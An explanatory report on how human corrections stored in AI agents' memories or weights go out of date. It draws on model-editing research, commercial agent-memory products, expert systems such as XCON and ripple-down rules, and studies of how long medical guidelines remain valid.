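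The retailer's March correction contains both kinds of information. The 30-day limit became wrong in September, but the example also taught the agent to distinguish marketplace orders from the retailer's own goods, which is still as useful. Discounting the example by age would weaken both lessons. Under Koren's approach, the retailer would keep the example and teach the model that the limit depends on the order date. Adding time steps to prompts gave weak results, which suggests that a date label alone may not teach this.

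### How an edit changes one fact

Model editing changes selected facts without fully retraining the model. Most methods describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "marketplace orders", "returns limit" and "14 days". To correct the limit to 30 days, they find the layers that matter most for the fact and change the weights there until the model gives the new answer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the result as W′ = W + N, where W is the original weights in those layers and N is the change. The MEMIT method can write thousands of facts this way, and the AlphaEdit method restricts N to changes that should barely affect other knowledge.

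SoLA, a system by Luo and colleagues, leaves the original weights unchanged. It trains a small add-on module for each edit, then freezes it. A lookup table links each module to a key, a list of numbers that represents the question. When a new question comes in, SoLA finds the nearest key and switches on its module if the distance is below a set threshold. Otherwise the original model answers. The threshold determines the correction's scope. If it is too strict, a reworded question gets the old answer of 14 days, and if it is too loose, a question about the retailer's own goods gets the marketplace limit.

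Keeping modules separate helped accuracy when edits accumulated. After a long series of edits to a model that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic, SoLA correctly classified 97 per cent of the edited documents. MELO, which also uses modules, reached 96 per cent, while MEND, which changes the weights directly, reached 19 per cent. MELO moves its keys as new edits arrive, and the more often it moved them, the more often it later picked the wrong module.

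Methods that edit a model's weights vary in how many edits they can make reliably. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, wrote facts into several models in batches. On Llama 2, the success rate of one method, MEMIT, on one set of factual questions fell from 86 per cent with 100 edits to 51 per cent with 1,000. Another method, AlphaEdit, had a success rate of 93 per cent with either 100 or 1,000 edits and 84 per cent with 10,000.

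### What further training does to edits

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular job. Cheng and colleagues tested how well edits survive fine-tuning in 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions unrelated to the edited facts. "Light" fine-tuning trains small add-on modules, and the ranges cover two versions of it. "Full" fine-tuning changes all the weights.

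| Model and editing method | Before | After light fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99% | 82–85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 78% | 44–45% | 81% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51% | 46–47% | 10% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93% | 50–52% | 24% |

Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, though how much varied widely. Full fine-tuning left GPT-J's edits almost intact but removed most of Llama 2's. These models are small and several years old, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

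Fine-tuning is also a poor way to retire a correction, because the old answer doesn't always return when an edit is lost. In one example, the model originally said an engraver worked in Paris, an edit changed the answer to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. Some edits that had failed at first began to work after fine-tuning. Edits to common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last longer than edits to rare ones.

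Studies disagree about whether leaving the edited layers out of fine-tuning protects the edits. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that it helps, possibly because an edit sits in a few layers while knowledge from the original training is spread over many. Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for 100 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2: 72 per cent of the edits worked when the edited layers were left out, compared with 98 per cent when all layers were trained. The 98 per cent may be a copying error, because it matches a figure they report for GPT-2 XL, and their main results give only 48 to 66 per cent for what appears to be the same test with all layers trained.

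Because these losses are hard to predict, the retailer would have to retest every trained-in correction after each round of fine-tuning. Retesting matters most for the refund ban, because training on an unrelated task could weaken it and nobody would notice until the agent made a bad refund.

### Reversing an edit that has gone stale

In SoLA, deleting a key undoes the edit, because the original weights never changed. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on five questions. When they deleted the keys for four, the model returned to its original answers on those four, and the fifth edit kept working. This illustrates the mechanism, but five questions are too few to show that deletions never affect other edits in a large table.

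Reversal is harder when the edit is in the weights. A company that kept a copy of the original model can restore it and reapply the edits it still wants. Without that copy, it has to work from the edited weights. An earlier method decomposes these weights into components and removes the strongest ones, where edits tend to concentrate, but this also removes edits the company wants to keep.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to undo only chosen edits. The method keeps the strongest components but gives each number in them a gate between 0 and 1 that can shrink it. Training adjusts the gates until the model answers the chosen questions roughly as it would with all the strongest components removed. A penalty discourages changes to how the model processes the rest of each question.

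The researchers made 100 edits to each model and reversed 50. They compared their method with editing the chosen facts back. The table shows some of the results on one set of factual questions. An edit counts as undone if the model's next word matches the original model's, and as kept if it matches the edited model's.

| Model and editing method | Undone, editing back | Undone, gates | Others kept, editing back | Others kept, gates |
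|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 97% | 95% | 77% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 98% | 97% | 56% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 61% | 73% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 38% | 47% | 47% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 40% | 41% | 46% | 49% |

The gates protected the other edits well on Mistral. On Llama 3 with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, both the gates and editing back undid fewer than half of the chosen edits and damaged about half of the rest. On a second set of facts, editing back preserved more of the other edits than the gates did. Reversing one edit at a time preserved more of the others than reversing 50 together. On Llama 3 with the SimIE editing method, the share preserved rose from 80 to 93 per cent with the gates and from 91 to 99 per cent with editing back.

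All these methods aim to restore the model's original answer, which is the right goal for an edit that was malicious or wrong from the start. For the retailer's stale correction, restoring the original answer would bring back the old mistake of 14 days. The retailer would need a further edit to 21 days, and it would have to know from its own records that the 30-day edit existed.

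## What deployed products do and what they have measured

Companies that sell agents with memory mostly keep corrections as separate records, which a person can edit or delete without retraining a model. GitHub has published the most about how it handles ageing records. In Copilot Memory, agents check a record before relying on it, and the system deletes any record that goes unused for 28 days. Copilot's agents write most of these records from their own work, so GitHub's figures cover agent memory in general rather than human corrections alone. Other products store corrections that people made or approved, but their makers report little about what happens when a correction goes out of date.

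### One memory in GitHub Copilot

GitHub hosts software projects, called repositories, and sells Copilot, a set of agents that write and review code. In an example from GitHub's engineers, the review agent reviews a pull request in which an experienced developer changes the same version number in three files, one each for the client program, the server and the documentation. The agent concludes that the three version numbers must always match and stores that conclusion.

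| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Keeping the version number synchronised |
| Fact | The number must match in the client, the server and the documentation |
| Citations | The file and line number of each of the three places |
| Reason | A mismatch can break the connection or cause subtle bugs |

A later session begins with the repository's most recent memories in the agent's prompt. If a developer then changes the number in only one file, the agent can point out the other two files. The agent is instructed to open the cited lines in the current branch, the copy of the code the developer is working on, before relying on the memory.

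If the lines still support the memory, the agent renews it. Agents originally did this by storing the memory again with a new date, but they can now upvote it instead. If the lines contradict the memory or no longer exist, the agent can downvote it and store a corrected version. If no agent uses the memory for 28 days, the software deletes it.

In January, GitHub (2026) announced that memories expire after 28 days, and it repeated this in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) when it switched the feature on for individual subscribers. But in its current documentation, GitHub applies the limit only to unused records and adds that the timer "may reset" after a successful check and use. Because the reset follows a check, a stale fact is less likely to stay in the store merely because agents keep reading it.

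GitHub considered a background service that would settle conflicts and remove stale records, but judged it too complex and expensive at its scale. The service would also have to handle differences between branches. If a team tries a new logging format on one branch and never merges it into the main code, the same memory can be right for one developer and wrong for another. Checking a memory at the time of use shows whether it is right for the branch the agent is working on. The check takes a few read operations and added no significant delay in GitHub's tests.

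The retailer could check its 30-day limit this way, but only if the record cited a place that always holds the current policy. A citation of version 7 would still pass in September, because the archived document gives 30 days. GitHub avoids this problem by checking the current branch instead of the version the agent took the fact from.

### What the 28-day limit removes

The limit most affects rules that agents seldom need. If agents need a fact at random times and each use resets the timer, the chance that the next use comes too late is about 2 per cent for a fact they need about once a week, 39 per cent for one they need once a month, and 73 per cent for one they need once a quarter.

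The check already protects the agent from most stale facts about code, and a record that no agent uses does little harm, so for these records the time limit mainly keeps the store small. The limit matters more for users' preferences, such as a wish for short descriptions of code changes. These records can quote the user's own words, but the quotation stays the same if the user later changes their mind. The agent has no code to compare a preference with, so it uses its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still applies. The time limit removes preferences the agent has stopped using, but one it applies every day can last indefinitely.

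Asking Copilot to forget something doesn't delete it. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026), Copilot downvotes the record where voting is available and directs the user to the settings page where someone can delete it. Only an administrator can delete a repository fact, so a user who assumes her request was enough could leave a wrong fact in a store that her colleagues share. Administrators can also switch memory off for a repository, which stops agents from reading or adding facts but leaves the existing ones in place.

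Users can tell Copilot to remember a convention or to correct one it has remembered. But in its documentation for the code editor VS Code, Microsoft advises teams to keep reviewed requirements in project documents or instruction files, where changes go through the team's normal review. Under this advice, the rules most like human-verified corrections belong outside the store with the 28-day limit. They do not expire there, and Chakrabarti found that developers rarely delete old instructions from such files.

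### GitHub's tests

GitHub's engineers worried most about outdated, incorrect or malicious memories, so they planted memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. GitHub reports that the agents consistently checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories, but it doesn't say how many cases it tested.

These memories were fairly easy to catch because both the claim and the citation were wrong. A stale memory may still cite lines that look right. If the team added a mobile app with its own copy of the version number, the three cited lines would still match one another, so the memory would pass the check and the agent would have no record of the fourth copy.

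In an offline test, agents first filled the memory store by working through old tasks. The engineers included many memories from abandoned branches to make the store unusually unreliable. The review agent then examined later pull requests. With memory, its precision (the share of its comments that were right) rose by 3 per cent and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4 per cent.

GitHub also ran live comparisons with developers.

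| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's pull requests that developers merged | 83% | 90% |
| Feedback on the review agent's comments that was positive | 75% | 77% |

The first result is substantial, since the share of pull requests that developers didn't merge fell from 17 to 10 per cent. The second is a small difference of two percentage points, but GitHub reports that chance would produce either difference less than once in 100,000 times. A two-point difference needs thousands of ratings in each group to reach that level of significance.

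All these figures compare memory with no memory, so they don't isolate the effect of the 28-day rule. To measure that effect, GitHub would have to hold the memories and checks constant and compare the 28-day limit with a longer one or none. The limit may have added to the gains, made no difference or reduced them by removing useful facts. Merging is also only a rough guide to whether a memory was current, because a developer may merge code without noticing that it follows an old convention.

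### Lessons that a person approves

Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* describes a case closer to a reviewer's correction. Snowflake, which sells a data platform, built a demonstration agent that answers questions about a fictional retailer's sales. The agent lacked three business rules: that revenue means net revenue, that the financial year starts in February, and that orders marked "INTERNAL" are tests.

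A user asked how many orders the retailer had in 2025, and the agent answered 11,450 when the correct number was 10,891. The user gave a thumbs-down and wrote only that the count looked too high. A language model compared this comment with the record of the agent's actions and flagged test orders as a possible cause. Instead of inventing a rule, it generated a question about whether certain orders should be excluded. The domain owner, a person responsible for that data, answered and approved a lesson that excludes "INTERNAL" orders from all metrics. As in *Agent Gym*, a rule takes effect only after a person approves it.

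Later, another user asked about orders from January to June 2026, and the lesson changed the agent's answer from 5,734 to the correct 5,451. On 33 new questions, the agent's accuracy was 48 per cent without the three lessons and 100 per cent with them. This shows that a correction can carry over to other periods, regions and measures. But Snowflake chose which rules the agent lacked, supplied exactly those rules as lessons and kept them all true during the test.

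Snowflake describes no time limit for approved lessons. If the retailer later used the "INTERNAL" label for purchases by its staff, the agent would leave real sales out of every total. The database would return no error, and the totals might be only slightly too low.

Databricks' *MemAlign* applies experts' feedback to judges, which are language models that grade agents' work. In one example, a judge approves a database query because it runs correctly. An expert rejects it because it uses raw tables instead of the company's certified ones, includes cancelled orders and ignores exchange rates. MemAlign stores such feedback as general rules, like "prefer certified tables", and keeps difficult cases as examples. When the judge grades new work, it receives all the rules but only the most relevant examples.

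If an expert changes her mind or a requirement changes, someone can delete or overwrite the old feedback, and Databricks's software updates the memory. This would help prevent rules from outlasting the records they came from, a problem in many stores. But several experts' comments may support one rule, and Databricks doesn't explain how the software decides whether to keep the rule when one comment is deleted. It also doesn't mention a time limit on feedback, so a person has to notice when it is out of date.

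The published tests of MemAlign add feedback but never remove any. With up to 50 examples, MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost $0.03 to adapt a judge. Methods that automatically rewrite the judge's prompt took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. On examples whose feedback the judge had already received, MemAlign often scored above 90 per cent, while the other methods tended to level off in the 70s or 80s. On new examples, MemAlign was better than the other methods at judging whether answers were correct and about as good on the other criteria.

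Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* reports a test of MemAlign on an agent that turns business questions into database queries. As the researchers added labelled examples, the agent's score rose from near zero to 70 per cent, about 5 per cent above that of an agent with expert-written instructions. A second test used unlabelled conversations from users' past sessions, which a language model had selected as helpful. With 62 of these, the score rose from 2.5 to over 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the expert-written instructions.

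Databricks also reports that its agents cited mistaken notebooks from earlier runs, then reused the results with more confidence. An agent that learned last quarter's table names may keep using them after someone renames the tables. Databricks says that real systems need provenance, confidence estimates, signs of freshness and periodic re-validation, but it reports no tests of these.

### Supersession at Cloudflare and recency at Mem0

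Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a service in which time alone doesn't change the status of facts or instructions. When the service stores a fact or instruction, a language model gives it a topic key, such as "editor preference". If an older record has the same key, the software marks it as superseded, keeps it as history and returns the new one in searches. New events don't replace old ones, and tasks fall in priority when the session ends.

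This design never removes a rule because of its age, so a valid rule doesn't expire just because it is rarely used. However, the topic keys determine which rule a new one replaces. If the model files the 30-day limit under "marketplace returns" and the 21-day limit under "outside sellers' refund period", both will look current. If it files every limit under "returns period", a new limit for the retailer's own goods will replace the marketplace one. The service also searches the original conversations, so it could retrieve an old statement even after a new record has replaced it. Cloudflare publishes no error rates for these steps.

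Mem0's *Agent Memory Staleness* describes an optional feature that ranks recently retrieved records higher without deleting the others. The software multiplies each record's relevance score by a factor that ranges from 0.3 for an idle record to 1.5 for one in recent use. An idle record may therefore need five times the relevance score of a recently used one to rank above it.

Mem0's test used eight memories and four questions. Before comparing the rankings, the tester ran 12 rounds of searches to build a history of use.

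| Question about | Rank of the right record, feature off | Rank, feature on |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's usual breakfast | 2 | 1 |
| Alice's current project | 2 | 1 |
| A customer's open support ticket | 1 | 1 |
| A penicillin allergy | 1 | Below 5 |

Mem0 says in its summary that the feature moved the right record to first place in three of four cases, but one of those records, the support ticket, was already first. The feature therefore improved two rankings, left one unchanged and worsened one. Trivia about the discovery of penicillin, which the earlier searches had retrieved more recently, took the allergy record's place. The allergy record ranked below the top five, so an agent that reads only the first five results would have missed it.

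Mem0 discloses this failure and advises customers to leave the feature off where most facts stay true until someone revokes them, such as allergies, legal commitments and security rules. The refund ban is also this kind of fact. Mem0 calls the feature "a ranking bias, not truth maintenance", and says applications should compare dates to resolve facts that have become wrong.

### Dismissed warnings in code review and security

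Developers often correct code-review and security tools by explaining why a warning is wrong. CodeRabbit's *Learnings* describes a review agent that suggests a more elaborate way of handling errors in a login system. A developer replies that her team avoids that approach because it makes faults harder to trace. The agent stores this preference with the developer's name, the file and the pull request. When users of Semgrep's security scanner dismiss a warning, they give a reason, and a language model tries to turn it into a memory that covers similar warnings.

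In Semgrep, a memory from an administrator's dismissal can take effect at once, while one from another user's dismissal waits until an administrator activates it. CodeRabbit by default applies a developer's correction immediately to the pull request that prompted it, and to others after that code merges. A company can instead give administrators between one and 30 days to reject the correction, and the software approves it if nobody acts in time. CodeRabbit describes no time limit after which a correction expires.

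Neither company describes automatic expiry. Semgrep lets administrators remove memories by hand, and CodeRabbit recommends a review every quarter. It suggests searching for topics where the team's practice has changed, and checking the oldest rules and those from people who are no longer active. Finding rules from inactive people depends on the record of who made each correction. CodeRabbit's dashboard also shows when the agent last used each rule.

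Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* describes a review agent that turns developers' reactions and replies into candidate rules and activates those that gather enough support. It also uses feedback to disable rules that stop being useful. This can work for rules that produce comments, because developers can object to them, but a rule that suppresses comments leaves developers nothing to object to. Bugbot partly fills this gap by also learning from problems that it missed and human reviewers found.

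Rules that silence warnings are common in security. Semgrep's *Inside the AI Memories Security Teams Are Writing* (2026) analyses thousands of memories, of which 25.6 per cent concern code that never runs in a live system and 21.9 per cent concern protections already built into a company's software. One memory records that every page of an application passes through a component that checks the user's identity, so warnings about missing checks are false alarms. If a developer later adds a page that bypasses that component, the memory could hide a real vulnerability. The analysis does not measure how many memories are out of date.

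Datadog's scanner investigates each warning afresh. Maring's *Reduce SAST false positives with agentic evaluation and Bits Memories* describes an agent that inspects the code leading to a suspicious line and treats past dismissals as evidence, "not a suppression list". If the new case differs from the old ones, the agent relies on the current code. This gives it a chance to notice that the page that bypasses the identity check is different. Maring reports no figures on how often the agent notices such differences.

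Semgrep's *Our AI Assistant is handling 60% of incoming triage work for customers* reports a large improvement in filtering false alarms after the company added memories. Semgrep measured this on warnings that users had confirmed to be false, so the test can't count the real vulnerabilities that a memory wrongly hides, which are the main danger when a dismissal is out of date.

### Anthropic's clean-up between sessions

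Most of these products change one record at a time, but Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a feature that rewrites a whole memory store. A model reads the store and one to 100 past sessions, then produces a new store with duplicates merged and stale or contradicted entries replaced with the latest value. The job usually takes a few minutes to a few hours, and the original store stays unchanged.

Keeping the original store makes mistakes reversible, because a company can inspect the new store and discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) also describes an automatic mode that skips this review. A company can give the model general instructions, such as which content to preserve unchanged, but instructions to edit a particular sentence usually have no effect. A reviewer who wants to change 30 days to 21 therefore has to edit the record directly.

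The model can only find changes that appear in the store or the sessions it reads, and mistakes in them can mislead it. If a customer mentions 21 days by mistake in July, the model could take that as the latest value. Anthropic doesn't report how often the process removes valid records or keeps stale ones. It does report that Harvey, a legal software company, saw its agents' completion rate rise about sixfold in Harvey's own tests, so the agents must have completed no more than about 17 per cent of those tasks before. The figure doesn't separate the effect of removing old records from the effect of adding new lessons.

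### Figures that companies have not published

These reports are good evidence that a design works in everyday use. GitHub's agents check memories for paying customers, and in GitHub's live tests, memory as a whole helped. Semgrep's customers have written thousands of memories, so people will take the time to record why a warning is wrong. Smaller demonstrations, such as Snowflake's, show that an approved lesson can help with questions the reviewer never saw.

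None of the companies reports what share of its expired or deleted records were still valid, or what share of the records in use are stale. GitHub doesn't say how often its agents find a contradiction when they check a memory, or how often they skip the check. The companies whose products store human corrections don't report how long those corrections stay valid, how many of them a later reviewer withdraws, or how much harm the outdated ones cause.

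GitHub could estimate the first of these figures with little effort by randomly sampling repository facts as they reach 28 days and checking their citations against the current code. If nine in ten still held, the limit would mostly be making agents rediscover facts they had already stored. If only one in ten did, a shorter limit might be better. Checking users' preferences and business rules like Snowflake's would mean asking the people who supplied them whether they still apply.

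## Records from decades of maintaining expert knowledge

Companies that sell agents have not published data on how long human corrections stay valid, but engineers and doctors have kept comparable records since the 1980s. They stored rules that experts had written or approved, used them for years and in some cases measured how fast the rules went out of date. This evidence concerns human-verified knowledge specifically, but it does not come from AI agents.

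### XCON's changing rules

XCON was an expert system, a program that applies rules based on specialists' knowledge. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used it to check customers' orders. Some orders combined incompatible parts or left out essential ones. XCON corrected these errors and worked out where each part should go in the computer's cabinets. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that Digital's factories had used the program regularly since January 1980 and that a typical computer had about 90 components to arrange.

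Carnegie Mellon University delivered the expert system XCON to Digital with about 750 rules. Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and by 1984 it had 2,500. Polit, who describes these years from inside the company in *R1 And Beyond*, says maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital later gave new maintainers a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

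*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. The program still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital designed a new rule language and began to rewrite XCON in it.

The 50 per cent figure only approximates the rate at which rules go stale. It includes changes that maintainers made to fix old mistakes, make room for new products or tidy the wording, and it leaves out stale rules that nobody noticed.

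Knowing that half the rules changed each year also isn't enough to calculate their half-life. If every rule had the same chance of changing, a quarter of the rules would be untouched after two years. If the same half changed every year while the rest described parts that Digital never redesigned, half would be untouched. Readers could tell these cases apart only if Digital had published how long individual rules lasted.

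### How ripple-down rules work

Ripple-down rules came out of similar trouble with GARVAN-ES1, a medical system that interpreted thyroid tests. According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, its developers maintained it for years and noticed that experts justified why a judgement was correct but never explained how they had reached it. The justification also depended on the situation in which someone asked for it. An expert who says "because it's a marketplace order" may only be distinguishing this order from the last one she discussed, not stating a rule for all orders. Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992), in *Ripple down rules*, therefore proposed using each piece of knowledge only in the context in which an expert supplied it.

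Suppose the retailer starts with one rule, which is to quote 14 days for every return. The rule is right for the retailer's own goods. In March the program applies it to a marketplace order, and the reviewer corrects the answer in four steps.

1. She enters the right answer, 30 days.
2. The program shows her the new case beside the one that prompted the old rule, and she picks a feature that distinguishes them. Here it is "marketplace order".
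3. The program attaches the new rule to the old one as an exception. It considers the exception only for cases in which the old rule would otherwise have given the answer.
4. The program keeps the March case with the new rule, so that later changes can be tested against it.

In September, a reviewer sees the program quote 30 days for a new marketplace order and changes the figure to 21. The rules now look like this.

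| Rule | Applies when | Answer | Case kept with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks about a return | 14 days | A kettle from the retailer's own stock |
| 2, exception to rule 1 | It is a marketplace order | 30 days | The order from March |
| 3, exception to rule 2 | The customer ordered on or after 1 September | 21 days | The order from September |

The reviewer could not have used "marketplace order" as the condition for rule 3, because the March case was also a marketplace order. She had to find a difference between the cases, and she used the order date. Nobody deleted or rewrote rule 2. Rule 3 supersedes it only for orders that meet the date condition, so a customer who ordered in August still gets 30 days.

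The method has a weakness when a change also applies to past cases, because the stored test cases can become outdated along with the rules they protect. If the retailer cut the limit to 21 days for all orders, including those from March, no genuine feature would separate the two cases. The reviewer would first have to change the stored answer to the March case.

The original version gives one conclusion per case, but a later version can give several independent conclusions because one blood sample may show two unrelated problems. In the later version, a new rule can affect cases stored with many other rules, so the program checks the new rule against all those cases.

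When developers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, they replaced about 650 complex rules with some 550 simpler ones, and they could develop ten rules an hour instead of about two a day.

### Pathology systems in daily use

The first large system built this way was PEIRS, which ran from 1991 to 1995 at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. It added comments to laboratory reports to help doctors interpret the results. About 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports received comments. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* says that PEIRS started routine work with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000, all built by a trainee pathologist. That is about nine new rules a week. PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to it, which was unrelated to the quality of its rules.

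Some of its developers founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. According to the same account, more than 90 sites use its software, with over 800 sets of rules and more than 28 million patient reports a year. The largest set has about 16,000 rules. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days' training, and the median time to add one is a minute or two.

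One set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. The total is about 98 hours at most, or about two minutes a rule, which matches the median. This excludes the time a pathologist spends reading the report and finding what is wrong with the comment before she opens the editor.

The company's logs also show that experts keep adding rules for years and can still do so quickly when a rule set is large or old. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) assumes that the experts continued because changes were necessary and the software made them easy. That is plausible, but the logs don't separate new knowledge from replacements for stale rules, so they don't show how long each correction remains valid.

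The sources also have ties to the product. Paul Compton, one of the method's inventors, holds a small stake in the company, and many of the figures come from its website. In all but one of the known industrial uses, someone who had already worked with ripple-down rules promoted them, so organisations without such a person might find the method harder to adopt.

Ripple-down rules rely on an expert seeing the wrong answer. A pathologist checked PEIRS's comments, so she could notice outdated ones. Across Pacific Knowledge Systems' customers, more than 80 per cent of patient-specific reports now go out without such a check. Laboratories can choose which reports need checking, but an outdated rule could last much longer if the reports it produces go unchecked. A retailer would face the same problem if it stopped reading its agent's transcripts because the agent rarely made mistakes.

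In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues studied a simple warning for unfamiliar cases. For each rule, the program records the range of each value among the cases that reached the rule by the same route. If a new case has a value outside that range, the program warns the expert. Suppose every marketplace order that reached the 30-day rule cost between £5 and £200. An order for £900 would trigger a warning, and the reviewer might find that the policy treats expensive goods differently.

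A warning like this helps with scope and some kinds of drift. It would miss version 8 unless the program recorded order dates, because a September order can otherwise look exactly like a March one. But if the program did record dates, almost every new order would trigger a warning, because it would be later than any before it.

### How long medical guidance lasts

Medical researchers have measured more directly how long expert knowledge lasts. They take published guidance, look for newer evidence and estimate how long each item stayed valid. Three such studies used different units, from a whole guideline to a single recommendation.

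*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues, 2001) assessed 17 guidelines from a United States government agency. The researchers surveyed members of the original expert panels and searched for new research. A guideline could need updating because of new evidence about benefits or harms, new treatments, or changes in which outcomes people considered important. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers reached no conclusion about the remaining one.

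They estimated that half the guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years (95 per cent interval 5.0 to 6.6), and that 90 per cent were still valid after 3.6 years (2.6 to 4.6). They recommended checking guidelines every three years.

In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) studied 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005. A systematic review collects and combines all the research on a question. The researchers looked for signs that a review needed updating, such as new trials that changed whether a main result was statistically significant or changed the size of the effect by at least half. They also looked for new findings that would affect doctors' decisions, such as evidence of harm.

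Signals appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median time without one was 5.5 years. Seven per cent of the reviews already had a signal on the day they were published. Reviews about heart disease and circulation reached a signal at 2.7 times the rate of the others. If the risk of a signal were constant, that rate would shorten a half-life of six years to a little over two.

Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues (2014), in *The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines*, followed 113 recommendations from a Spanish national programme. They counted a recommendation as out of date when new evidence meant it had to change. About one in five was out of date after three years, and they warned that waiting more than three years to review a guideline may be too long.

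### The shape of the survival curves

This table compares two of the studies with the constant risk implied by a single half-life. The half-life for reviews matches their median, and the half-life for recommendations matches their first year.

| Years since publication | Reviews without a signal | With a half-life of 5.5 years | Recommendations still valid | With a half-life of 8.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
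| 0 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 85% | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% | 86% | 85% |
| 3 | – | 69% | 81% | 78% |
| 4 | – | 60% | 78% | 72% |
| 5.5 | 50% | 50% | – | 63% |

The reviews stay close to the curve, except for those already out of date at publication. In a decay formula, these exceptions would lower the initial confidence from 1 to 0.93.

The recommendations lasted slightly longer than expected from the first-year rate. About nine of the 113 went out of date in the first year, then seven, five and four in the next three years. A mixture of short-lived and durable rules would produce this decline, but the numbers are small enough that chance could also explain it.

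For whole guidelines, by contrast, the risk of going out of date was low at first and rose with age. This may be because a panel reads the latest research before it publishes and new trials take years to finish. If the risk had been constant, a half-life of 5.8 years would have left a tenth of the guidelines out of date after about 11 months. Shekelle and colleagues estimated that this took 3.6 years, and even the lower end of their interval is 2.6 years. The estimate is based on only 17 guidelines, so exactly how the risk changed with age is uncertain.

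These results don't support one decay curve for all expert knowledge. The measured rate also depends heavily on whether the unit is a whole guideline or a single recommendation. Suppose a guideline contains 20 recommendations that change independently, each with an 81 per cent chance of staying valid for three years. The chance that all 20 stay valid is only about 1 in 70, yet most of them would still be valid. A retailer that withdrew every correction linked to a revised policy would make the mistake Salas measured in his synthetic test, which is discarding corrections that still hold.

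### Hospital rules that failed silently

A rule can also stop working while the knowledge in it is still correct. Hospitals use clinical decision-support rules, which remind doctors to order a test or warn them about a drug. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One rule reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can harm the thyroid. The hospital changed its internal identifier for amiodarone in another system, but nobody updated the rule. Patients whose records had the old identifier still triggered the reminder, but those with new prescriptions did not, so the number of reminders fell gradually. The failure lasted for years, until one of the researchers noticed during a demonstration that the reminder didn't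 appear.

A rule about testing children for lead stopped working after someone accidentally edited it. In another case, a software upgrade set off many unnecessary alerts. In yet another, a fault in an outside company's drug classification made the software suggest aspirin or a similar drug for patients who were already taking one.

Doctors have nothing to report when a reminder fails to appear, which helps explain why the amiodarone failure lasted so long. The researchers also surveyed the doctors in charge of information systems at other hospitals. Of those who replied, 93 per cent had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw one at least once a year. People who had seen a malfunction may have been more willing to reply, but the failures were not unique to one hospital.

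The same could happen to a correction that applies only when an order has the code "MKT". If the vendor changes this code to "3P", the correction no longer matches new marketplace orders, and the agent goes back to its old answer. An agent that searches its memory by similarity of meaning might still find the correction, but rules with exact conditions, like those in *Agent Gym*, would not apply.

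Most of the usual checks would miss this. A person comparing the correction with the returns policy would find 30 days in both. Replaying the stored March case would also succeed, because that case still contains the old code, so the test has to use a recent order. A ban that no longer matches any refunds looks the same as one that nobody has tried to break, so the refund ban needs the same kind of test.

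A change in how often a correction applies is another warning sign. If the 30-day rule usually matches 40 conversations a day and suddenly matches none, something has probably changed. A cumulative-sum test on the daily counts could detect such changes even when nobody knows whether the answers were right. The amiodarone rule shows why the test should detect slow declines as well as sudden stops.

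### Rates, costs and units for agents

Some agent memories lower their confidence in stored knowledge much faster than the expert knowledge in these records changed. If every XCON rule had the same chance of changing, about 5 per cent would change in 28 days. For systematic reviews with a half-life of 5.5 years, the figure is about 1 per cent. Springdrift's default half-life of 30 days lowers confidence by nearly half in 28 days.

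But a retailer shouldn't copy the slower rates, because medical guidance mostly changes as research accumulates, whereas a policy team can replace a returns limit in one day. XCON's rules changed as Digital released new products, which is closer to the retailer's situation, but their rate of change reflected Digital's product line in the 1980s. The retailer's own version history is a better guide.

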